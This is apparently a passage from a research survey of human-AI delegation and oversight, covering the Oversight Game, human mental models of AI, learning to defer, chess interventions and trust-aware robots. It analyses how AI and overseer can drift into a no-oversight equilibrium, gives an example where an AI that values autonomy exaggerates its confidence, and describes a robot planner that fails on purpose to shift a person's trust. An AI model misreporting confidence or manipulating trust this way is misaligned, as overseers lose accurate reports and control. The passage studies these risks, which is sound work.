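Overman and Bayati say that the top right cell represents highly autonomous systems, where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. The two players choose at the same time because a person can't watch every decision, so she is in effect always choosing whether to pay attention.

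If the AI plays, it also never sees whether she would have overseen the action, a point made in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, which uses the same four choices. An AI that has stopped asking therefore gets no more evidence about her from this game.

### When more autonomy can't hurt the person

Overman and Bayati's main results are about Markov potential games. When only one player in such a game changes policy, a shared score called the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. If both players keep making small changes that improve their own payoffs, they will end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone.

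Each player's value in such a game is the potential plus a private term that depends only on what the other player does. The person's private term might include the annoyance of being asked. Overman and Bayati's ask-burden condition requires that this term never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing, which means that being asked must not be good for her in itself.

Under the ask-burden condition, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some state, the person can't lose (Theorem 1). Suppose the AI gains 2. The AI can't affect its own private term, so the potential must rise by 2. If the person's private term rises by 1 because she has one fewer question to answer, she gains 3. But if she likes being asked and her private term falls by 3, she loses 1. The ask-burden condition excludes this case, so the theorem doesn't cover a user who wants her assistant to ask before it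 runs anything on her computer.

The theorem also holds for a series of such switches, as long as the person's own policy stays the same. In practice, though, someone whose AI asks less and less may start paying less attention.

### What the designer has to set

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use

*reward = −λ × [unsafe action] − c_ask × [AI asks] − c_over × [person oversees]*,

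where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They prefer this reward because designers may not know what the frozen AI was originally trained to want, whereas people can specify everything in the formula. The designer has to list the unsafe actions in each state, put a price on asking and overseeing, and choose the penalty *λ*. With identical rewards, Theorem 1 is true by definition, because anything that is better for the AI is equally good for the person.

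Theorem 2 is about pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action, where an action counts as unsafe only if the designer has listed it. If any such pair exists, one such pair requires the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight further without making the pair unsafe.

The designer also has to make the penalty large enough that breaking the rules is never worthwhile. Overman and Bayati's condition is

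*λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)*,

where *γ* is the discount factor and *η* is the smallest chance of an unsafe action under any policy pair that isn't completely safe. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a price of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the penalty has to be above 20/*η*. A penalty of 50 is therefore enough only if every unsafe pair has more than a 40% chance of causing a violation. Policies that choose at random can have a much smaller chance than that. The proof also gives violations their full weight however late they happen, although the game discounts later rewards, so the necessary penalty can be even higher.

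Their other guarantees are also loose. If each correction makes the result at most *ε* worse, the whole task gets worse by at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*). With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, corrections that each lose 0.1 could add up to a loss of 10, which equals the reward for reaching the goal in the experiment below.

### An overseer who only avoids lava

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an AI to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt paths. They then froze its policy and put lava in three places on the paths, and the AI walked through all three.

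Overman and Bayati wanted to represent a person who is worse at the task than the AI, so their simulated overseer could recognise immediate danger but didn't know where the goal was. If the AI asked and she oversaw, a random safe move replaced the one the AI had proposed. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The AI and the overseer learned separately.

The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training rounds, and the pair still reached the goal. Both players intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end. The overseer didn't need to know a good route, because after a random step out of danger the frozen policy could usually find a route from there.

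They repeated the experiment, this time deducting 0.05 from the AI's reward for asking and 0.5 from the person's for overseeing. There were still no violations at the end, when the AI asked about 40% of the time and the person oversaw about 32% of the time. For unequal rewards like these, they prove that if the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the person's value by at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *κ* is the largest private difference in reward. In this experiment the bound is 4 × 0.5/0.01 = 200, equal to the penalty for stepping in lava four times, which is too loose to explain why the experiment went well.

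The players also learned where the lava was by letting the AI walk into it in the simulation. An overseer who can recognise immediate danger was enough to prevent all violations after training, but not during it.

### Two language models share a task

The second experiment uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. Overman and Bayati had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a short decision process with safe steps and two or three risky ones. They used 114 scenarios for training and 30 for testing. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and another played the human. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned the two copies separately, using the same reward.

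In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give her party guests access to her smart lock from 8 p.m. The assistant might let in the wrong people or grant access that never expires. Without oversight, the first mistake has an 80% chance and the second 75%, and each loses 40 points. Each step of asking or overseeing loses 3 points, and finishing the task is worth up to 30.

An assistant that never asks has an expected value of 30 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. If it asks at every step and the human always oversees, the pair's expected value is about −18. Overman and Bayati put the value of asking only at the two risky steps at about 21, but their own probabilities and payoffs give between 10.5 and 12.6. Asking selectively is still clearly the best of the three.

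Across ten training runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps, and the human model oversaw 99.8% of them. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%, although in one run the AI asked at 19.3% of safe steps.

The AI's prompt already told it to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action risky, and the human model's prompt gave it similar advice about when to oversee. Both rates were therefore around 85% at risky steps before training. They changed more at safe steps, where they started at 40–50%, so the models mostly learned to stop interrupting unnecessarily.

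Overman and Bayati used a model in place of the human because they wanted to know whether two separate learners could learn to coordinate. They consider tests with real people important future work. Their two learners began as the same model and saw almost the same description of every step, so it isn't surprising that they agreed about which steps were risky. A real overseer may notice other things or be unavailable. The researchers also built the scenarios so that oversight always prevented the violation.

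### How both can learn to stop checking

Theorem 2 shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. If the person always trusts, asking only lowers the AI's reward, so it should play. If the AI always plays, overseeing only wastes the person's attention, so she should trust. Playing and trusting in every state is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, however large the penalty for unsafe actions. Separate learners are guaranteed to end up close to an equilibrium, but ending up close to this one would satisfy that guarantee too.

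Whether they learn to cooperate depends on how they start. At the first risky step in the smart-lock scenario, oversight prevents an expected loss of 32 and asking loses 3. For that step alone, asking is worthwhile only if the human oversees more than 3/32 of the time, or about 9%. The same calculation applies to the human's decision to oversee. Both models started at about 85%, so they learned to cooperate. In the gridworld, the threshold was only 0.1/50, or 0.2%.

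A busy person who approves almost everything without looking could easily fall below 9%. The AI would then learn that asking achieves nothing, and once it stopped asking, she would have even less reason to look. Overman and Bayati designed their game to address this kind of gradual loss of control, in which people unintentionally rely too much on an AI. They leave the problem of AIs that deliberately work against their overseers to other research.

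Their guarantee also assumes that the AI doesn't value autonomy for its own sake. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a different oversight game, in which the AI reports how likely its action is to succeed. The AI gains something whenever the person lets it act alone and loses something, such as the square of the error, when the probability it reports is wrong.

Suppose the person approves any action with a reported chance of at least 80%, and approval is worth 0.04 to the AI. If the true chance is 65%, the AI loses 0.15² = 0.0225 by reporting 80% but gains 0.04 from the approval, so it does better by exaggerating. The same is true for any chance between 60% and 80%, and the person can't tell these actions from ones that really have an 80% chance. In the Oversight Game, an AI that valued autonomy this much wouldn't need to exaggerate, because it could act without asking and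 the person couldn't stop it.

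## How people form a model of an AI and decide what to hand over

In the Oversight Game, the AI learned to ask because the simulated human usually looked when asked. A real user decides what to hand over and when to look based on her picture of the AI. She forms that picture from her prior expectations and the few results she has seen, and experiments show that people make fairly consistent errors in forming it.

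### Expectations before any evidence

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 online workers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12 questions, the participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. A third of the participants never found out how anyone had done, so their estimates show what people expect before they see any results. On average, they estimated that another person had scored 0.8 points more than they had, and the AI 3.0 points more.

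The participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less across types of problem. This may matter more for delegation than the high score. A user who thinks a colleague is good at art history and hopeless at maths will give him only the art history questions, but she has no reason to be selective with an AI she thinks is about equally good at everything.

The January 2023 experiment used language models that are now long out of date. People could reasonably expect a current model to beat a random person at trivia, so the 3-point gap is weak evidence about today's users. The belief that an AI is uniformly good most needs retesting.

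### Judging an AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what people conclude from an AI's successes and failures, such as ChatGPT passing a business-school course but miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They propose that people use "human projection", assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for an AI.

In their model, a person believes that the AI has an overall level of ability, which she doesn't know. She thinks its chance of success rises with its ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. She therefore treats failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability. Test designers use the same reasoning to score people. But she mistakenly measures a task's difficulty by how well people do on it.

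Suppose she thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one would solve 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one 70% and 10%. If she sees it fail a hard task, the chance that it is strong falls from 50% to 31%. If it fails an easy task, the chance falls to 6%. But if the AI's failures have nothing to do with what people find hard, she should draw the same conclusion from both. (These numbers are invented.)

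Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that people do. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their predictions fell about half as steeply with difficulty as those of 222 participants who were predicting another person's answers, so they didn't treat the AI just like another person. They also lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

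### Handing over everything or nothing

Someone who projects in this way assumes that a single level of ability determines performance on every task, so if the AI beats people at one task, she expects it to beat them at the others too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the AI for only some tasks, even when that would be best. The proof uses a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which her beliefs fit what she sees as well as her mistaken model allows, and her choices are best given those beliefs.

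They tested the prediction on 117 participants, who handed 60 maths problems one at a time to a person or an AI and saw each result. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, the participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI.

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything, and 55% chose the best plan. When the experimenters presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% gave it everything and 73% chose the best plan. A human-like design may make people more likely to judge an AI as if it were human.

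More than half the participants in both groups chose the split that the strict theory rules out, so projection looks more like a tendency than a rule. The mistake also made little difference here. The best plan solves 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, while giving everything to the AI solves 13.2 and giving everything to people solves 10.1.

Projection can also make people reject a useful AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that usually answers parents' questions well. Half saw useless but understandable answers, and the other half saw equally useless answers that were further from the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while a recommendation for baby food is not.

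The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. Few people in either group later used Dewey (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people), so the evidence on later use is limited.

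### What carries over from one task to the next

Many people now use one assistant for different jobs. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how an assistant's record at one job affects what people hand over at the next. Their 240 participants checked grammar, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

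Participants who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next about 3 points more confident. That figure allows for lasting differences between people, though perhaps not completely. A simpler analysis gives about 4 points. Some people are more optimistic about machines, and each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with an initial estimate about 8 points higher.

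Biswas and colleagues say that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system's mistakes on one task are some evidence about how it will do on another. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely an AI's skills are correlated. The participants couldn't know this, and the experimenters had set it by hand.

Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. At the start, they said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Biswas and colleagues used these responses to work out how firmly each person held her first estimate and how far Bayes' rule should move it. People moved their estimates about half that far.

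Suppose a user starts the grammar task expecting the AI to be right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. The AI then gets three of ten right. Bayes' rule would lower her estimate to 49%. If she updates only half as much, her estimate falls to about 60%, twice the AI's true rate of 30%.

Participants' beliefs about the AI strongly affected whether they delegated. With confidence in their own ability held constant, a 20-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 47%, which would move someone from delegating half the time to about 59% of the time. A 20-point increase in confidence in their own ability lowered the odds by about 27%.

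These estimates suggest that success at one task only modestly affects delegation at another. If a user leaves the first task 40 points more confident in the AI, she starts the next about 12 points more confident. She would then delegate the first question of that next task about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

Scripted answers made it possible to compare people's learning with an exact standard, because every answer was clearly right or wrong and the AI's accuracy stayed fixed. But the script also tied each accuracy level to one task. The AI always did badly on grammar, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of seeing a poor AI from the effect of having just checked grammar. Real users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they presumably learn even more slowly.

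### Quiz players and their AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines how skilled people rely on real AI systems, using 24 quiz matches with 23 expert players and 16 AI agents. It covers 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each team had up to three people and picked up to two AIs from a pool. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since surpassed.

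The delegation decisions came from questions whose clues get easier as a moderator reads them. The first player to buzz gets to answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, while a wrong one before the end of the question loses 5 and shuts out the whole team. An AI could buzz by itself, and its teammates couldn't take the answer back, so this was delegation without an override. The team could only mute the AI in advance, and the mute lasted for the rest of the match. After a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

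In a May 2026 draft, Gor and colleagues report that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. A muted AI still gave advice on the other questions, because a team might distrust its timing but value its knowledge.

On those other questions, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and chose a final answer. According to the draft, the teams' first answers were 42.8% correct, a randomly chosen AI's were 59.4% correct, and the final answers were 81.7% correct. Always picking the better of the team's two AIs would have scored 77.6%. But the question writers had looked for questions where people and AIs have different weaknesses, which gives a mixed team more to gain than it might have elsewhere.

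The published paper reports under-reliance of 3.7% and over-reliance of 1.5%. A team under-relied when its first answer was wrong and it failed to adopt a correct one from an AI. It over-relied when it gave up a correct first answer for an AI's wrong one. The draft reports slightly higher rates, 3.9% and 1.7%, based on 998 and 666 cases. No first answer can be both right and wrong, so these cases should total at most 1,440, but they total 1,664. Both rates are therefore best treated as approximate.

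These rates are low on average but vary widely. In the draft, teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure of their wrong answer. Over-reliance was highest when a team was correct and neither AI agreed with it. Teams gave up their correct answer in 12.9% of these 62 cases.

### When an AI agrees with a mistake

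Teams did worst when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one. In these cases, under-reliance rose to 60.7% in the published version, which attributes the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The equivalent figure in the draft was 64.5%, based on only 31 cases.

Bias may be only part of the explanation. A team that sees one AI agree with it and another disagree is in a two-to-one majority, and sticking with the majority is often sensible. The 60.7% covers only the cases where the majority was wrong. In the draft, teams whose correct answer had at least one AI's support gave it up 0.5% of the time, so they could partly tell good support from bad. They may still have given the agreeing AI too much weight, but we can't tell how much from the rate alone.

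When people and AIs disagreed, using the AI's reported confidence to pick the answer was hardly better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Of two AIs, RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and Magicarp correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Each score might mean something to a person who knows that AI, but a team can't assume that an answer with 93% confidence from one AI is more likely to be right than an answer with 87% from another.

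The players seem to have noticed this. An observer who watched recordings of the matches found that, of the revised answers that involved a real choice, players based only about 2% on confidence scores, about 55% on agreement between the two AIs, and about a third on their own knowledge.

Explanations also influenced players, who tended to choose ones that contained quotations or resembled the question, although neither was a good sign that the answer was right. Explanations that cited specific clues as evidence were both more persuasive and more often correct.

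Even so, the teams got better at using their AIs during the tournaments, which lasted only a few hours. When the AIs disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

### Automation bias and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system and give too little weight to other evidence, including one's own knowledge. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on unreliable automation "misuse" and under-reliance on reliable automation "disuse". Misuse lets bad actions through, while disuse can mean overriding good actions or never handing over the work at all. Override logs don't show work that was never handed over.

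People can rely on an AI too much or too little. Gor and colleagues cite a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. Biswas and colleagues cite the opposite effect, algorithm aversion, in which people become reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even when it does better than the alternative.

Algorithm aversion seems to conflict with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. Human projection might explain both. An error that looks stupid to a person may destroy her trust at once, while an ordinary error may barely change it. This is only a guess, because the studies measured different things.

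Bad luck is also easy to mistake for misuse. The research-group head in the email example stops a draft only if she puts the chance of a leak above 5%. If she correctly puts it at 2%, she is right to let the draft go out, even if it then causes a leak. In the quiz figures, every correct answer that a team gives up for a wrong one counts as over-reliance, even if the team had good reason to switch.

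The same problem affects the muting results. In the draft, 73% of mutes came later than they would have with perfect foresight, which Gor and colleagues treat as over-reliance. But a team that starts with no knowledge of an AI has to see some mistakes before it can decide whether to mute it, so part of the delay is time spent learning.

### When a better AI makes a worse team

A user's model of an AI can also become wrong when the AI changes. Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse if the AI no longer matches the user's model of when it fails. Kelly and colleagues cite this work for the wider point that an AI that performs well alone can harm a team if people can't predict its behaviour.

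Suppose an email assistant writes 80 routine replies and 20 replies to journalists. The old version gets every routine reply right and 10 of the press replies wrong. Its user has learned this, so she reads only the press replies and catches all 10 mistakes. An update then cuts the total number of mistakes to 5, but 4 of them are in routine replies. She still reads only the press replies and catches just one mistake, so the number of bad emails she sends rises from zero to four even though the assistant has become more accurate.

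She could avoid this by reading everything again, but then the update would take up the time it was supposed to save. If she finds out about mistakes only when someone complains, and changes her mind as slowly as the participants in the belief-updating experiment, she could keep the old habit for a long time. The damage comes from the four replies that the old version would have got right, and she can't detect them from the new version's overall accuracy.

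The effect also works in the other direction. Gor and colleagues describe another 2019 study by Bansal's group, in which teams did better once people understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, although the AI was no more accurate. Neither of the 2026 experiments above tested an update, so they don't show how strong the effect is with current systems.

### Taking advice and giving up control

People don't hand over every task they think an AI could do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 participants and everyday dilemmas that have no correct answer. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure each participant's values, then built three AI advisors for that person. One matched the person's values in its decisions, one in its reasons and one in both.

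In one dilemma, the user has to choose between attending a close friend's party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows the advice for someone who values caring for others more than achievement, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| Advisor agrees on | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
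| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | The friendship needs you not to overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular advisor shared the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that presents an alternative in terms they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so a simpler possibility is that some participants chose this advisor because they agreed with its decision.

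The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment, choosing a charity or screening job applicants. They could consult one of the advisors, let it act for them, or refuse to use any. They refused in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act. The tasks and advisors were the same in both cases, so the difference reflects how much control the participants were willing to give up. They refused in 27% of cases when an advisor would draft a message for them to review, but that figure is harder to compare because the tasks were different.

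The preference for the advisor that shared only their reasons also disappeared. Across the new tasks, participants chose the advisor that shared both their decisions and their reasons slightly more often, though no advisor was clearly ahead. This may be because people can ignore advice they dislike but have to live with a decision they let the AI carry out. The change could also have arisen because participants had to guess from the advisors' answers to the dilemmas how the advisors would handle the new tasks.

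Participants who strongly preferred one value over another were more likely to refuse help. The third with the strongest preferences refused help in 41% of drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. When the advisor would act for them, the strength of their preference made no clear difference.

People may refuse to delegate to an AI even if they don't expect it to do badly. Their willingness to delegate is hard to judge from imagined tasks. The participants let an AI act for them in 62% of cases, but their decisions didn't affect any real job applicants or send any real messages.

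## What an AI gains from a model of the person it works with

People decide what to hand to an AI using a rough picture of what it can do. An AI can similarly decide which cases to send to a person, using a model of her as simple as an estimate of which ones she tends to get right.

### Handing over the right cases

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) studies a system that can either make a prediction itself or leave the decision to an expert. Researchers call this learning to defer. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the loss from deferring has two parts, one for the expert's mistakes and a fixed one for using the expert at all. If a mistake counts the same whoever makes it, the AI should hand over a case when

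*the person's chance of being right − the cost of asking > the AI's own chance of being right*.

Both chances apply to the specific case, so a person who is better on average may still be the wrong one to ask. As an invented example, suppose the email agent sorts 100 messages into "urgent" and "can wait", and asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a mistake because it takes the person's attention.

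| Messages | AI is right | She is right | Her figure minus the cost of asking | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 routine | 98% | 97% | 87% | The AI |
| 20 about grant rules | 65% | 95% | 85% | She |
| 20 about software | 65% | 60% | 50% | The AI |

If the AI sorts every message alone, it makes 15.2 mistakes on average. An AI that uses only its own confidence can't tell the last two groups apart, because its confidence is 65% in both. If it hands over all 40 messages in those groups, the pair's loss is 14.2, counting the questions. If it also takes into account where she is weak, it hands over only the 20 about grant rules, and the loss falls to 11.2.

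To learn when to defer to an expert, the AI needs past examples of the expert's decisions. One component is trained to make predictions and another to choose when to defer. The number of mistakes is a poor training target because it jumps in whole steps as the system changes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* therefore uses a smooth substitute and proves that it is consistent, meaning that the best solution to the substitute problem is also the best solution to the original one. Later research cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the method to handle several experts, missing records of their decisions and limits on their workload.

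The 2024 formulation treats the expert as a fixed predictor whose answer depends only on the case, but a real person may also react to being asked. If the group head knows she receives only the messages the agent finds hard, she may read them more carefully than those in the agent's training data, or tire of them and answer carelessly. Either way, the agent's figures for her would be out of date.

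### A manager for two error-prone parties

Learning to defer treats each case separately, but in a longer task, whoever acts now affects what happens next. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) describes a manager program that chooses at every step which of two parties will act.

The two parties have to cross a 10-by-15 maze together. One represents the AI and learned its route by Q-learning. The other represents the human and uses instance-based learning, a psychological theory in which a decision maker values an option by its past outcomes, with more weight on recent and frequent memories. On certain squares, one or both parties may ignore what they have learned and step off the best path.

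The manager isn't given the probability that each party will make an error, and it can't observe which move its chosen party makes. Its only feedback after each game is whether the pair reached the goal and how many steps they took. It has to learn from 20,000 such games which party to choose on each square.

When both parties had a 25% error rate on their bad squares, the manager usually, but not always, picked the party that was safe on that square. Fuchs and colleagues think this is partly because an error-prone party still acts correctly three times out of four, so either choice often leads to the same result. When the rates were 25% and 75%, the manager almost always chose the better party on squares where both could err. The manager did up to 38% better than one that chose at random, and the team improved on the error-prone parties' own performance by up to about 80%.

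These are the largest gains in a simulation where the human is also a program. Switching control carries no penalty in the maze, whereas a driver who gets the wheel back for a second first has to work out what is happening on the road. The simulated human also can't override the manager to take the task back if it has misjudged her.

### Chess moves for the player who has to continue

An AI can also use its model of a person to choose actions that suit what she will do next. A strong chess engine such as Stockfish recommends the move that is best if the player continues perfectly, but most players don't play perfectly.

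Suppose one move wins 95% of games for a player who finds a difficult follow-up, but only 20% for a player who misses it. A quieter move wins 70% either way. Someone who finds the follow-up 40% of the time will win 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50% of games after the sharp move, so she should get the quiet one. Someone who finds it 90% of the time will win 87.5% and should get the sharp one. (These numbers are invented.)

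Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turn this into a rule for an AI that can replace a player's move. Let *V(s)* be the result she can expect from position *s* if she plays on as usual. Let *Q(s, a)* be the result she can expect if the AI plays move *a* and she then continues as usual. If the AI may intervene only once in a game, it should choose the move with the highest *Q*, at the point where *Q − V* is largest. (In the centaur model, *V* and *Q* described what the person expected to happen. Here they describe what a player like her actually achieves.)

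The rule is exact only for a single intervention. If the AI will step in again later, the player won't continue as usual, and *Q* no longer describes the rest of the game.

To estimate *V* and *Q*, Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, with the player's rating as one of its inputs. They then simulated single interventions in 500,000 positions. Moves tailored to the player beat Stockfish's at every level, but the advantage was only a little over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400.

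Another simulation let the AI intervene repeatedly. For 800-rated players, the adapted moves did better than Stockfish's until the AI was choosing about half of all moves, but for 2400-rated players they did better only up to about 5%. Beyond those levels, Stockfish's moves did better, because what the person would have done matters less as the AI plays more of the game itself.

### The test with 20 players

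Differences this small could take tens of thousands of games to detect with real people. Narayanan and colleagues therefore picked 100 positions where their model predicted that the adapted move would gain at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and the expected human move. They recruited 20 players to play 600 games from these positions, with each player playing ten games after a human move, ten after a Stockfish move and ten after an adapted move. The move was already on the board when the player took over, and the opponent was a program that imitated a human.

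For players rated below 2000, the adapted moves did significantly better than both alternatives, by more than 35 points at the lowest level. For the strongest players, the adapted moves did no better than Stockfish's, although the model had predicted the same minimum gain of 20 points for these players.

The researchers chose positions with the largest predicted gains, which may explain part of this failure. The adapted move normally gains a 2400-rated player about 0.3 points, so a predicted gain of 20 is unusual. Some positions chosen this way will suit the adapted move, but in others the model has probably underestimated the player.

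The study shows that a model of a person can improve the help she gets, at least in positions where the model predicts a large benefit. It doesn't show how much she would gain in an ordinary game, or whether she would accept a modest-looking move if she could refuse it.

An AI that keeps a player out of positions she handles badly may also deprive her of practice. But its model of her could also help teach her. In a preliminary analysis, interventions for weaker players often came when the opponent's king was exposed, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that these players may need help finishing an attack.

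### Trust as a hidden variable

The chess players had to accept the AI's move, but when a person can override an AI, the AI's plan also depends on how much she trusts it, and her trust changes as she watches it work. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) includes trust in the robot's planning problem as a hidden part of the state, which the robot has to infer from how its actions turn out and whether the person overrides them.

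In the task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The accompanying table shows the reward for each result.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 online participants to estimate how trust changes and how it affects overrides. Trust, which they measured on a scale from 1 to 7, rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. Failures lowered trust more when it was high.

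In their model, the person's trust determines *b*, her estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object. She lets it continue with probability

*1 / (1 + exp(−v))*, where *v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)*.

For the glass, *v* is 12*b* − 9. She lets the robot take it 5% of the time if she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of success, and 86% of the time if she thinks it has a 90% chance. For a bottle, the same change in her estimate raises the figure only from 62% to 71%. A robot that is good at the task should therefore start with the bottles, which she will probably let it take anyway, and leave the glass until she has seen it succeed.

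Chen and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust and went straight for the glass. Both robots always succeeded, so every override was unnecessary. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants overrode the trust-aware robot 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they never overrode it on the can and overrode it 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

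The evidence for the trust model itself is weaker. The model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust, even though it had two adjustable numbers per object instead of one. Average trust also didn't differ significantly between the two groups in the experiments. The robot may have gained mainly by attempting the safe objects while people were still wary.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same idea to a supervisor who may take over when a robot runs into an incident.

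### Why more trust can make things worse

Chen and colleagues then changed the task so that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should take the glass herself. She is less likely to do so if the robot has spent the first few minutes earning her trust.

They also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The best plan under their model starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If she lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles and reaches for the glass last, when she is likely to stop it. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that she saves the glass by more than 0.9/7.8, or about 12 percentage points.

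A robot designed to maximise trust instead reached for the glass first, while trust was low and it had the least trust to lose, and then tried to build trust with the other objects. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's reward. No people took part in this comparison, so it depends on the learned model of trust being right.

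Trust improves the result only when it leads the person to let the robot work where it performs well and stop it where it doesn't. A single trust score can't fully represent this, because she may need to trust the robot with bottles but not with glasses, a limitation Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their robot arm couldn't speak, but one that could might warn her about the glass instead. If the robot fails on purpose, it also gives her a false picture of how well it handles bottles, an example of the problem in the next section.

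### A kitchen for two

In Chen and colleagues' model, the person doesn't consider what the robot thinks of her. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) reports that team performance and trust both improved when a robot calibrated both sides' beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities. A later experiment with a language model was less encouraging.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and an AI make burgers in a shared kitchen. They have to cook beef, chop lettuce, assemble each burger and serve it before the order expires. They can get in each other's way in the narrow kitchen or start the same job by mistake.

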